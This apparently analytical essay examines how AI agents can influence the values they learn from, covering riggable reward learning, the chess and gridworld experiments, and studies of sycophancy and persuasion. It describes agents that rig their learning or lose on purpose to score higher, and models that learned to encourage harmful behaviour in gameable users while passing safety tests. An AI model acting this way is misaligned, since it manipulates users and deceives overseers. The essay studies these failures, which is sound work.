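| Initial reward | By the one the person starts with | Can hold the person to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | By the ones the person would have had without the system | Can't help the person improve on that course, and can still cause harm |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the current one, but with influence forbidden | Often allows only inaction |
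| Myopic reward | By the current one, looking only one step ahead | Favours clickbait, and limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | By one that the designers choose as correct | Someone has to choose, and harm is still possible |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could have must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The UD in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguous desirability". Among the policies that pass its test, ParetoUD picks one such that no other passing policy does better than it for some reward functions without doing worse for others.

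Some of these notions resemble existing methods. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to optimising real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training language models on human ratings. Raters judge a response after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

Scoring by initial reward isn't necessarily safe, even though the agent can't benefit from changing the standard. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his reward function, the agent will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. The agent can also move a person away from the values it is serving. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he never tries. An AI assistant that serves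 this ambition motivates him to write. Derek then finds that he hates being a poet, and his new reward function gives his life as a poet −10 at every step. The agent gains nothing from his unhappiness, which is a side effect of what he originally asked for.

Looking further ahead can make influence more or less attractive to an agent. Converting Bob benefits the agent only from the third step, so a shortsighted agent would not convert him. Clickbait pleases users at first but then makes them distrust the recommendations, so an agent that considers only the next step chooses it, while one that looks further ahead avoids it until near the end.

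The researchers conclude that all eight notions either risk bad influence or are too cautious. But the two faults did not do equal damage in the five small cases where they worked out and graded the best policy under each notion. They judged the policy under the constrained notion, which is the closest to a zero-effect rule, desirable in three cases and roughly desirable in the other two. Natural shifts reward, which they compare to path-specific objectives, received bad grades for Derek and for clickbait. The case against the constrained notion therefore depends on the good that an inactive system fails to do, which these examples can't measure because inaction is acceptable in all of them.

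### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and would object.

Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob. A nudge scores −100 when she is tired and 100 when she is energised, and the transitions between her two states match those between his. Yet many people would think the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone. If they are right, no rule based only on the formal structure can give the correct answer in both cases.

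The same is true of the criteria in the earlier sections. Average effects, individual effects and control incentives all depend on how actions change the variables and on what rewards follow. Both are identical for Bob and Diana, so a rule that uses only these criteria must treat the two kinds of influence the same way, and a zero-effect rule forbids them both.

One possible reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are usually false or that Diana may have signed up for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model could separate the two cases, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. They also mention scoring outcomes by how a person with correct beliefs would judge them. That might protect Bob, but designers would have to decide which beliefs are correct and which disagreements are about values rather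 than facts.

Diana's case is also less clear than the argument needs. The researchers rate leaving her alone as roughly desirable and nudging her as hard to assess, and they mention the risk of paternalism. Their argument shows that the formal structure can't settle such cases, but it doesn't show that the trainer should nudge her.

### When a correction counts as influence

People also change their minds about what an AI system should do after watching it work, and developers rely on this when they correct a system. The two criteria make such correction difficult because Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process open to these changes to be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. Even in the parents example, designers would have to define "asking" and "parent".

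Suppose the child has only its mother to ask. She currently says "doctor", but there is a 30% chance that she would switch to "banker" after watching the child spend a day in a hospital. The child's learning process always accepts her latest answer. If the child stays at home, its expected reward function is R_D. If it goes to the hospital, its expected reward function is 0.7R_D + 0.3R_B. The process is therefore riggable, and so influenceable too.

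The mother's change of mind could be the kind of correction we want the child to accept. But with rewards of 10 for banker and 1 for doctor, the child expects a reward of 3.7 from the visit and 1 from staying at home, so it has a reason to go whether or not it will learn anything there. If it can also faint on purpose at the sight of blood, it can make the correction more likely.

The designers can repair the process by treating the correction as the discovery of a fact. They define the correct career as the one the mother would choose after a fair trial day, and the child begins with a probability of 0.3 for "banker". Going to the hospital then has no effect on the expected reward function. But this works only if the designers foresaw that a trial day would matter and specified what makes it fair. People want to be able to correct AI systems largely because they expect problems they haven't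 foreseen. If the mother changes her mind for a reason nobody allowed for, the child must either ignore her or follow a rule that it might have been able to exploit.

The same disagreement appears under Armstrong's 2017 post. Someone who thinks the mother's considered view was implicit in her all along will see the correction as evidence. Someone who thinks she formed the view while watching the child will see it as an effect of what the child did. If she formed it that way, a strict zero-effect rule makes the child disregard it, even if she reasoned well.

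### Who decides what is legitimate

A strong reply from supporters of a zero-effect rule is that tests of legitimacy usually appeal to somebody's values, which the agent may also have influenced. Bob's conversion and Diana's workout both pass if people only have to approve of the change afterwards. Requiring approval beforehand would block the workout, along with any therapy that a patient resists at first and is later glad of. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express preferences about how their own preferences should change. This would record Bob's objection, but a persuasive system could influence those preferences too.

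*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that people are more likely to trust an AI system that follows their values closely, so the system is also more likely to shape those values. But the paper argues against freezing people's preferences, because this could prevent the experiences through which values often change. It cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of past, present and future values. If an AI system chose this way, the weight on future values would again let it raise its score by making those values easier to satisfy.

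ParetoUD is meant to avoid the choice by requiring a policy to be acceptable under every reward function that the person could come to have under any policy, including a manipulative one. If the personal trainer could convince Diana that exercise is harmful, its policy would also have to be acceptable under the reward function she would then have. The rule may therefore allow an agent to do less if it is better at manipulating people.

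Recent tests of language models also need a baseline, which differs from test to test. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for conversations in which the AI changes a user's moral judgements in ways that don't reflect the user's "authentic values". Anyone applying this test has to know which values are authentic, and that is hardest to tell when the user has been talking to the system for months.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) avoids that difficulty by taking the user's stated value as given. A simulated user has a highly unconventional value, such as a concern with palindromes, and must decide whether to act on it when doing so means giving up something like money. The assistant scores well if it respects the value and badly if it steers the user towards the money. This is a clear test of whether an assistant overrides a value, but it doesn't test whether the assistant instilled that value, so one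 that had earlier persuaded the user to care about palindromes would still pass.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the right response to changes over a longer period depends on the cause. An AI system should give people's later moral judgements more weight if they are better formed, but treat the variation as noise if the judgements are merely unstable. Some people's answers shifted gradually in ways that fitted more than one explanation, so the answers alone didn't show which response was right.

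Another kind of test concerns the means of influence instead of the result. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training language models to have particular values, includes a rule that AI systems should influence people only through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing what the person's values were or should become, so the reply above largely doesn't apply to it. In causal terms, the rule forbids any effect on a person's values along some paths and allows effects of any size along others.

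Deciding which paths of influence are legitimate is difficult. A system that showed voters only true reports of one party's scandals would be using evidence. The same paper also forbids undisclosed nudging towards a conclusion, which seems to cover this case. But any selection of facts favours some conclusions over others, and somebody has to judge when the selection has gone too far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

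Designers can sometimes avoid the dispute by scoring the agent against a standard that is separate from the people it affects. If a tutoring system's reward comes from an outside exam, the system can greatly change its pupils' interests and ambitions while a zero-effect rule still protects the exam and its marking. A companion chatbot rewarded for its user's satisfaction lacks this separation, because the values it changes also determine its score.

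## Influence that cancels out in expectation and still corrupts the result

*Average-neutral influence* changes the outcome in particular cases but leaves the mean unchanged. It passes the average criterion, even in cases that hardly anyone would call legitimate. An agent can profit from such influence without making any reward function more likely. The child with four equally likely worlds has this kind of influence, so it may not be harmless even though the child can't use it to make the easier career more likely.

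### Winning by losing

Armstrong and colleagues give an example from chess in which a coin toss decides which side the agent plays and which reward function it gets. On heads, the agent plays white and gets the reward function R_W, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black and gets 1 − R_W, which is 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

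| Coin | Side the agent plays | Function without the swap | Function with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | white | R_W | 1 − R_W |
| Tails | black | 1 − R_W | R_W |

Each function appears once in each of the last two columns, so R_W has a probability of one half whether or not the agent makes the swap. After the toss, nothing the agent does can change its function. The process is therefore unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it is much easier to lose a game on purpose than to win one. Suppose it is evenly matched with an opponent who is trying to win, and no game ends in a draw. It then expects a reward of ½ without the swap and nearly 1 with it.

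If the coin would land the same way with or without the swap, the swap lowers the probability of R_W from 1 to 0 after heads and raises it from 0 to 1 after tails, so its individual effects cancel like those of the transplant on Rheia and Kronos. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, a blog on causal inference, notes that a policy maker may regard a drug that saves 10% of the population and kills another 10% as equivalent to one that does nothing. The chess agent's two options aren't equivalent to it, because a reward function is worth more to it on one side of the board than on the other.

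The formulas show the same gap. Unriggability fixes only the average reward function, whereas the agent maximises

Σ P(h_n | π, ξ) × e_ρ(h_n)(h_n),

where each history is scored by the reward function that came with it. In chess the average function is ½R_W + ½(1 − R_W), which equals ½ however the game goes. An agent that received this average function as its reward would have no reason to prefer any move to any other. Everything the chess agent gains above ½ comes from the way functions are paired with games, and unriggability doesn't restrict the pairing.

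Making the reward functions offer equal points wouldn't solve the problem, because the two chess functions are already balanced. Each gives at most 1, and before the toss neither is easier to score well on than the other. A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* objected that giving an agent more points for killing people than for making cake sounds like a bad incentive scheme. Equal points might well remove the motive for manipulation in that example.

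Whether the process counts as riggable depends on when the agent can make the swap. If the agent could make it after seeing the coin land heads, the swap would change the probability of R_W from 1 to 0, and the process would be riggable. The agent would still lose on purpose, as it does when it makes the swap in advance.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, described a similar case in the Alignment Newsletter in May 2020. A student, Sandra, learns her project deadlines from her teacher, Trisha. Sandra doesn't know which projects are hard, but she manipulates Trisha into giving early deadlines to the easy ones and late deadlines to the hard ones, perhaps by persuading her to estimate the work before setting each date. The number of early deadlines stays the same, so the process is unriggable, but Sandra never has to finish a hard project early. Shah thought that the process would probably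 count as uninfluenceable too, depending on the exact formalisation. It would count as influenceable if we treat the deadline that Trisha would otherwise have set for each project as a fact about the world, because Sandra has changed some of those deadlines.

Armstrong had noticed the problem of pairing by 2014. *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* contains an early version of his case of the easy and hard options, and a stricter rule that anticipates his 2015 law about facts. For any facts that the agent's action doesn't affect, the expected probability that those facts hold *and* a given reward function is correct must be the same for every action. This rule forbids the swap in chess. The swap doesn't affect how the coin lands, but it changes the probability that the coin lands heads *and* R_W is correct from one half to zero.

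### Choosing at random instead of waiting

An agent can also use influence that cancels out on average to save time and gain more reward. In the 2017 example, the agent can either wait for a human to choose between two reward functions or pick one at random itself. Suppose the agent is a household robot with ten turns, and the human will choose after the third. One function gives a reward of 1 for each turn spent tidying, and the other gives 1 for each turn spent cooking.

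If the robot waits, it guesses for three turns, worth ½ each on average, then spends seven turns on the right task, for an expected total of 8.5. If it picks a task at random immediately, it works on that task for all ten turns, for an expected total of 10. The probability of tidying is one half either way, and it stays at one half on every turn while the robot waits. An unriggable process can therefore count the random pick as learning, and a robot with such a process will pick at random.

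The random pick agrees with the human's choice only half the time, so the robot's ten turns are worth either 10 or 0 by that choice, or 5 on average. The robot gains 1.5 by its own measure but loses 3.5 by the human's.

This example has the same structure as the parents example, with the human in place of the mother and the random pick in place of the father. The four combinations of their answers are equally likely. Unlike the random pick, the human's choice is presumably related to what the human wants. But the average criterion depends only on how likely each answer is, so it doesn't distinguish between the two sources.

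The stricter rule from 2014 would forbid the random pick too, if what the human would have chosen counts as a fact. The probability that both the human would choose tidying and tidying is correct is one half if the robot waits, and one quarter if it picks at random.

### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues simulated such a substitution and two kinds of rigging in the four-column, three-row grid where a child can visit its parents, collect money or collect a stethoscope.

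| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| | money | | |
| father | child starts here | | mother |
| | stethoscope | | |

As before, the money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An episode ends when the child reaches the money or the stethoscope, walks into a wall, or has taken ten steps. The first parent the child visits determines the child's reward function, and until then each function has a probability of one half.

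The experiment compares a standard agent, which follows this rule unchanged, with a counterfactual agent, which follows the uninfluenceable version. The default policy in that version is to walk east three times. This leads to the mother and then into the wall, so the counterfactual agent's correct reward function is whichever one the mother would name.

Both agents are Q-learners. They face 36 situations, because the child can be in any of twelve squares and can be certain of banking, certain of medicine or undecided. The child explores at a rate of 0.1, and each new experience of an action in a given situation changes the predicted reward less than the one before. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up and averaged the results. They used four priors:

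| What the child believes | Learning process | Standard agent's best policy | Its own estimate | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | riggable | visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | takes the money at once, 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | riggable | take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope at once, 0.9 |
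| All four worlds are equally likely | unriggable but influenceable | ask the father and act on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | asks the mother and acts on her answer, 5.0 |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | uninfluenceable | ask the father and act on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | does the same, 5.2 |

When the child is sure that the mother will say "banker", it learns nothing new by visiting her. The standard agent goes anyway, because the learning process makes banking certain only once she has spoken. Going to the mother and then back to the money takes five steps instead of the one needed to go straight there, so the agent gets 9.5 instead of 9.9.

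When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them, because an answer would commit it to the doctor function. A comment under *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* describes a child who reasons the same way. The child knows its mother will say that taking a cookie is wrong, but doesn't consider it wrong until she says so. It therefore takes the cookie without asking. Another commenter objected that a confident prediction of a scolding should already count as evidence. The counterfactual agent does treat its prediction as evidence, and goes straight to the stethoscope.

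These two failures are vivid, but both come from riggable processes, so they are not evidence against the average criterion. The only average-neutral influence in the experiment occurs when all four worlds are equally likely. The standard agent then asks the father because he is closer. A visit to him takes three steps in total, including the last step to the money or stethoscope, while a visit to the mother takes five. The results in each world are:

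| World | Standard agent takes | Reward by its own estimate | Reward by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | money | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BD | stethoscope | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| DB | money | 9.7 | −0.3 |
| DD | stethoscope | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average | | 5.2 | 2.45 |

Asking the father instead of the mother saves the agent two steps, worth 0.2. Judged by the mother's answer, though, it lowers the agent's average reward by 2.55, from 5.0 to 2.45. The agent would have done better by that measure if it had asked neither parent. Taking the money at once is worth 9.9 if the mother favours banking and −0.1 if she doesn't, which averages 4.9. Asking the father halves this because the agent gives up the money whenever he says "doctor", even though his answer doesn't change how likely the mother is to favour banking.

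When the parents are certain to agree, both agents ask the father and expect 5.2. The mother would give the same answer, so taking the shorter walk loses nothing by either measure.

### A standard for the right answer

The figure of 2.45 depends on assuming that the mother is right. Nothing in the parents example makes her a better authority than the father. Armstrong and colleagues chose a default policy that leads to her and treated the resulting counterfactual process as correct when judging both agents.

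If we take the father's answer as correct instead, the ranking reverses. The standard agent asks him and gets 5.2. The counterfactual agent still does what the mother says, so it gets 9.5 in BB, 0.5 in DD and −0.5 in each of the other two worlds, for an average of 2.25.

| Correct answer | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent | Take the money at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother's | 2.45 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
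| The father's | 5.2 | 2.25 | 4.9 |
| The first answer the child hears | 5.2 | 5.0 | — |

The last row applies the learning rule that the standard agent was given. Under that rule, the standard agent's result is not corrupt, and the counterfactual agent merely walks further than it needs to. If one parent is right but nobody knows which, the standard agent averages 3.825 and the counterfactual agent averages 3.625. Both would do better by taking the money without asking.

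So "corrupt" has to mean that the learned reward function differs from some correct one, and the average criterion doesn't specify which function is correct. It requires only that each policy lead to the same mixture of functions on average. In the robot example, most people would treat the human's choice as correct because it has an authority that a random pick lacks. But that authority comes from our understanding of the situation, and in the formal model the two are just observations with the same probabilities.

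Even the chess example depends on an assumption about what the designers wanted. Suppose they were building a practice partner that should let beginners win, and they attached the reward functions the wrong way round. The swap would then correct their mistake, but its average and individual effects would be the same as before, and so would the agent's reason for making it. Similarly, Trisha might decide that giving hard projects later deadlines is a better policy than the one she had before Sandra interfered.

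Influence and error can also come apart when there is a clear standard. In another of Shah's examples in the Alignment Newsletter, Alice really does prefer apples to bananas, and a robot infers that she likes whichever fruit she eats. The robot finds apples easier to grasp, so it throws away the bananas, watches her eat an apple and concludes that she likes apples. It has rigged its learning and reached the truth. Now suppose a second robot, which thinks either preference equally likely, throws away one of the two fruits at random. Its influence is neutral on average, but it will be wrong about Alice half the time. The average criterion rejects the first robot's learning and can accept the second's, although the first robot happens to be right. (It would have reached the same conclusion if Alice had preferred bananas.)

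Shah attributes the problem to designers training the robot's behaviour but not its updating rule, so the behaviour learns to exploit the rule. On this view, an imperfect updating rule is enough to cause the problem, even if the reward function is unambiguous. The remedy would be to improve the rule along with the behaviour, as assistance designs such as CIRL try to do. Shah adds that this can also go wrong if the prior or the updating rule is misspecified.

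The individual criterion doesn't supply a standard either, but designers have to choose one to satisfy it. To make the parents process uninfluenceable, designers have to say which career is correct in BD, where the parents disagree. Any choice satisfies the criterion. If the chess designers choose the swap as the default, for example, the correct function is always the one that rewards the agent for not winning. The agent then can't influence its reward function, and it will try to lose every game.

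Armstrong deliberately left the choice of standard for later. *Learning and manipulating learning* puts the question of how to learn before the question of what to learn, because we should check that an agent is learning about some real feature of the world before asking whether it is the right feature. The post compares the second question to David Hume's problem of deriving what ought to be from what is, because observable facts don't establish what people prefer without assumptions that connect the two.

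A correct reward function also doesn't guarantee that the agent leaves people alone. A later comment under the same post describes a learning process that is always certain of the reward function its designers specified, which counts how often the human teacher smiles. No action can change that certainty, so the process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable. But the agent has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling, which would harm the teacher.

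### How much the guarantee against sacrifice covers

A defender of the average criterion can reply that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. This rules out one of the failures in the gridworld, where the child visits its mother before taking the money. That route gives the child 9.5 under the banker function and −0.5 under the doctor function. Going straight for the money would give it 9.9 and −0.1, which is better under both.

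But the guarantee doesn't cover the other failures. The child that avoids asking when both parents would say "doctor" gets −0.1 under the doctor function but 9.9 under the banker function, so its policy is not worse than taking the stethoscope under *every* function. Even this riggable process therefore involves no sacrifice. When all four worlds are equally likely, the child that asks its father may end up with the money or the stethoscope. Each is better under one of the two functions, so the guarantee holds, but the child still does badly when judged by its mother's answer.

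In chess, the guarantee holds trivially and doesn't establish whether the agent will try to win. The two reward functions always add up to 1, so any result that scores lower under one scores higher under the other. No policy can be worse than another under both functions, so the agent couldn't sacrifice reward with certainty even if the process were riggable.

The defense that the agents are only following the rules they were given would excuse riggable processes just as well. A child that knows its parents disagree, and asks the one who will name the easier career, is also following its rule. It is still fair to trace the problem to the rules. The designers of the chess agent allowed the swap, and the designers of the gridworld let the first answer settle the matter. If they wanted something else, they should have written a different rule.

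A better defence is that exact neutrality is rare. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* argues that further information about the parents would usually upset the balance between them, so designers may rarely encounter a process that is unriggable but influenceable. This is less reassuring in the chess example, where the balance comes from a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and the agent can learn nothing about the result before it decides whether to make the swap.

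## Influence that cancels out across a population of users

The swap in the chess example has no average effect because the agent doesn't know how the coin will land. That average is taken over one agent's uncertainty about its world. People who study chatbots usually average over many people instead, comparing the mean opinion of those who talked to a chatbot with the mean opinion of similar people who didn't.

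### Averaging over worlds and averaging over people

An agent's average effect over its own uncertainty can be zero when its average effect across users isn't, and vice versa. Suppose a chatbot is about to discuss a new tax with a million users, who rate the tax from 0 (oppose) to 1 (support). Its arguments will either raise everyone's rating by 0.2 or lower everyone's by 0.2, and it considers the two equally likely. The average effect over its uncertainty is zero, but the mean rating across users is certain to change by 0.2.

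Now suppose the arguments raise half the users' ratings by 0.2 and lower the other half's by 0.2. The average effect across the population is zero. But if a user's earlier messages reveal which way their rating will move, the chatbot can predict its effect in each conversation. A process that learns each user's reward function from that user's rating is then riggable, because the earlier messages are part of the history.

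The two averages are equal if the chatbot knows the proportions in the population but nothing about the particular user. The chatbot can learn about the user from a few messages, much as the child learned from the neighbour's remark.

### Same mean, same distribution, same opinions

Suppose half the users would rate the tax at 0.6 without the chatbot, and the other half at 0.4. The chatbot could reinforce these opinions or reverse them:

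| | Without the chatbot | Opinions reinforced | Opinions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters (half the users) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Opponents (half the users) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In both cases half the users shift by +0.2 and half by −0.2. We can check for influence with three tests of increasing strength:

- The *mean test* asks whether the mean rating is the same with and without the chatbot.
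- The *distribution test* asks whether the same share of users gives each rating.
- The *individual test* asks whether each user gives the same rating.

Reinforcement passes the mean test but fails the distribution test, because opinions have spread out. Reversal passes both, because the two halves have only swapped places, but it fails the individual test, because every user's opinion has moved by 0.2.

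A formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) shows what reversal requires. If Y(0) is a user's rating without the chatbot, Y(1) the rating with it, and τ the difference, then

Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(τ) + 2 Cov(Y(0), τ).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when users with high ratings tend to move up and negative when they tend to move down. Reinforcement gives 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, and reversal gives 0.01 + 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.01. The spread therefore stays the same only if users with higher ratings move down by the right amount.

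That would be quite a coincidence. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) makes a similar point, that it is hard to imagine a practical case where a treatment has substantially different effects on different people but shifts the whole distribution by a constant amount. This seems right for a finely graded scale. Yes-or-no outcomes require no such coincidence, because the share of people who say yes determines the whole distribution. Any influence that passes the mean test therefore also passes the distribution test. The transplant table is an example. Chatbot developers also rely heavily on yes-or-no data, such as a thumbs up or a choice between two replies.

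### Pooled and personal reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a program that learns from many people's choices to predict which replies people prefer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses the standard version, which gives each reply a score r. The probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 90% if A scores 2.2 higher.

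Suppose half the users choose a blunt reply over a gentle one 90% of the time, and the other half choose the gentle reply 90% of the time. A single model fitted to all users' choices gives the two replies equal scores. Models fitted to each person's choices score the blunt reply 2.2 higher than the gentle one for half the users and 2.2 lower for the rest. If the chatbot then reverses everyone's preference, the pooled model stays the same, but the score difference changes sign in every personal model.

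If people's preferences before the influence are the right standard, the personal models are now wrong for everyone, although each still predicts its user's present choices. The influence has not corrupted the pooled model, but that model never described any individual user's preferences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that a chatbot trained on average preferences may serve some groups badly, and that the average can hide what causes people in different groups to prefer one reply to another.

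Whether the chatbot has an individual effect in the pooled model depends on the choice of unit. For uninfluenceability, the units are possible worlds, each containing the whole population. If the chatbot's influence cancels out across users in every world, the chatbot has no individual effect on the pooled reward function. The pooled function can therefore meet this strict criterion even though the chatbot changes every user. To rule this out, a designer has to apply the criterion to each user's own reward function.

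Influence that cancels out in people's opinions may not cancel out in a reward model. Suppose half the users have a score gap of 2 in favour of the blunt reply, and the other half are indifferent. The chatbot raises the first gap to 3 and lowers the second from 0 to −1, so the mean gap is still 1. But the share of choices that favour the blunt reply falls from 69% to 61%, because the first half already chose it nearly every time and had little room to choose it more. The gap in the pooled model falls from 0.80 to 0.45. A study that finds no change in mean opinion therefore doesn't show that a reward model trained on the same people would stay the same.

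### Targeting a small minority

The average effect on a population can also be close to zero because the agent influences only a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with language models trained directly on users' ratings, so the feedback that the models manipulated was also their training reward.

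In one of their settings, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use or theft. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used another copy to simulate the users' ratings. They repeatedly collected conversations and retrained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated ones. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage the harmful behaviour.

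The researchers then made only some users *gameable*, meaning a chatbot could win their approval through harmful behaviour. The background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with the rest. The result held when the notes didn't say outright that a user was gullible.

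The small size of the minority doesn't protect it, because the model is maximising

Σ_c P(c) × r(c, a_c),

where c is a kind of user that the model can recognise, P(c) is how common that kind is, and r(c, a_c) is the average rating that such users give to reply a_c. The reply to gameable users affects only one term of the sum. The best reply to them is therefore the same whether they make up 2% of the population or half of it, although with fewer of them the model has fewer chances to discover it.

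Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its reply. As Williams and colleagues point out, it can therefore learn only the tricks that work on average across all raters. In that case, the average over the model's uncertainty equals the average over the population.

Targeted manipulation is hard to detect from overall scores. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxic language. When the researchers mixed safety data into the training, the test scores improved, but the model still behaved harmfully in the therapy setting.

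Trials with people would face a similar problem. Suppose a chatbot moved each gameable user's rating of some policy by 0.5 and had no effect on anyone else, so that the population mean moved by 0.01. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, a trial would need about 14,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. A trial of only gameable users would need about six in each group.

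Like the recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, this experiment involved no real users. Williams and colleagues say that using real people in these settings would have been costly and possibly unethical. They argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users would reward harmful replies, which seems a modest assumption. But their experiment doesn't show how large that fraction is, or how easily a model could recognise the real users who belong to it.

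### Do agreeable chatbots push opinions apart?

Sycophantic chatbots might push supporters and opponents of a policy in opposite directions, so their influence could cancel out across a population. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), a news report on the study, describes the first experiment, which randomly assigned 1,083 Americans to one of four chatbots. Three of the chatbots discussed gun control. One of these affirmed the person's views, one challenged them, and one had no special instructions. The fourth chatbot talked about cats and dogs.

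*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group, and the challenging chatbot made them 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity. In the third experiment, the effect of sycophancy came mainly from one-sided facts rather than praise.

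Extremity is a useful outcome here because a change in the spread of opinions shows up as a change in average extremity. If we measure extremity as distance from the midpoint, its average in the tax example is 0.1 without the chatbot and 0.3 when the chatbot reinforces opinions. The average is also 0.1 when the chatbot reverses opinions, so a trial that compares average extremity would miss the reversal.

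The design in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) can also detect reversal. The researchers gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how much money to invest or to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The table gives the effects of each chatbot compared with deciding alone, in standard deviations.

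| | Leaning towards a higher choice | Leaning towards a lower choice | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.012 | +0.021 | −0.033 |

The ordinary chatbot moved both groups by about a tenth of a standard deviation, in opposite directions. If the groups are the same size, the average effect is −0.005, which is almost zero. The chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap between the groups, even though it tended to favour arguments for the user's own side. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push the groups apart.

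So influence that cancels out on average isn't necessarily harmful. On tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think it mentioned considerations that people had overlooked, and that these outweighed its sycophancy. The more sycophantic chatbot didn't move either group significantly, possibly because the two effects were about equally strong, in which case it could still have changed individual people's decisions.

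These results conflict less with those of Rathje and colleagues than they appear to. In both studies, making a chatbot more sycophantic produced more extreme positions than making it less sycophantic, and an ordinary chatbot didn't make people more extreme on average. The studies also covered different topics. Rathje and colleagues asked about divisive political issues, while Conlon and Schwardmann asked mostly about economic decisions. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that political conversations with language models changed people's attitudes, but found no evidence that they narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, whereas organised group deliberation had narrowed it.

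Whether an effect cancels out can also depend on how researchers code the outcome. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. If both people in a quarrel consulted the AI and each became more convinced, both their scores would rise on a scale of "how right am I?". On a scale from "the first person is right" to "the second person is right", however, their scores would move in opposite directions, and the average might not change.

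These four studies measured people's attitudes, intentions and choices, and nobody trained a model on the results. They show that chatbots can have opposite effects on different people, but not that a system learned the wrong reward function as a result.

### What the large persuasion trials average over

The largest experiments on persuasion mainly report averages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Conversations moved opinions an average of 9.4 percentage points towards the position the researchers had assigned to the model. Among people who had disagreed with that position beforehand, the average was 15.2 points. The effect therefore varied between people, perhaps partly because those who already agreed had less room to move.

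Giving the models information about the person added only 0.43 points on average. That average could come from very different patterns, even though its small size suggests that tailoring isn't very important. Everyone might have moved by an extra 0.43 points, or 2% of people might have moved by an extra 21.5 points and the rest no further than they would have otherwise. Only the second pattern would resemble what Williams and colleagues found in simulation.

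Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion, and used it to choose the most persuasive replies. Persuasion was the purpose of this training, so the study isn't an example of a system corrupting the reward it was supposed to learn. Although they used a reward model, the outcome they reported was people's opinions.

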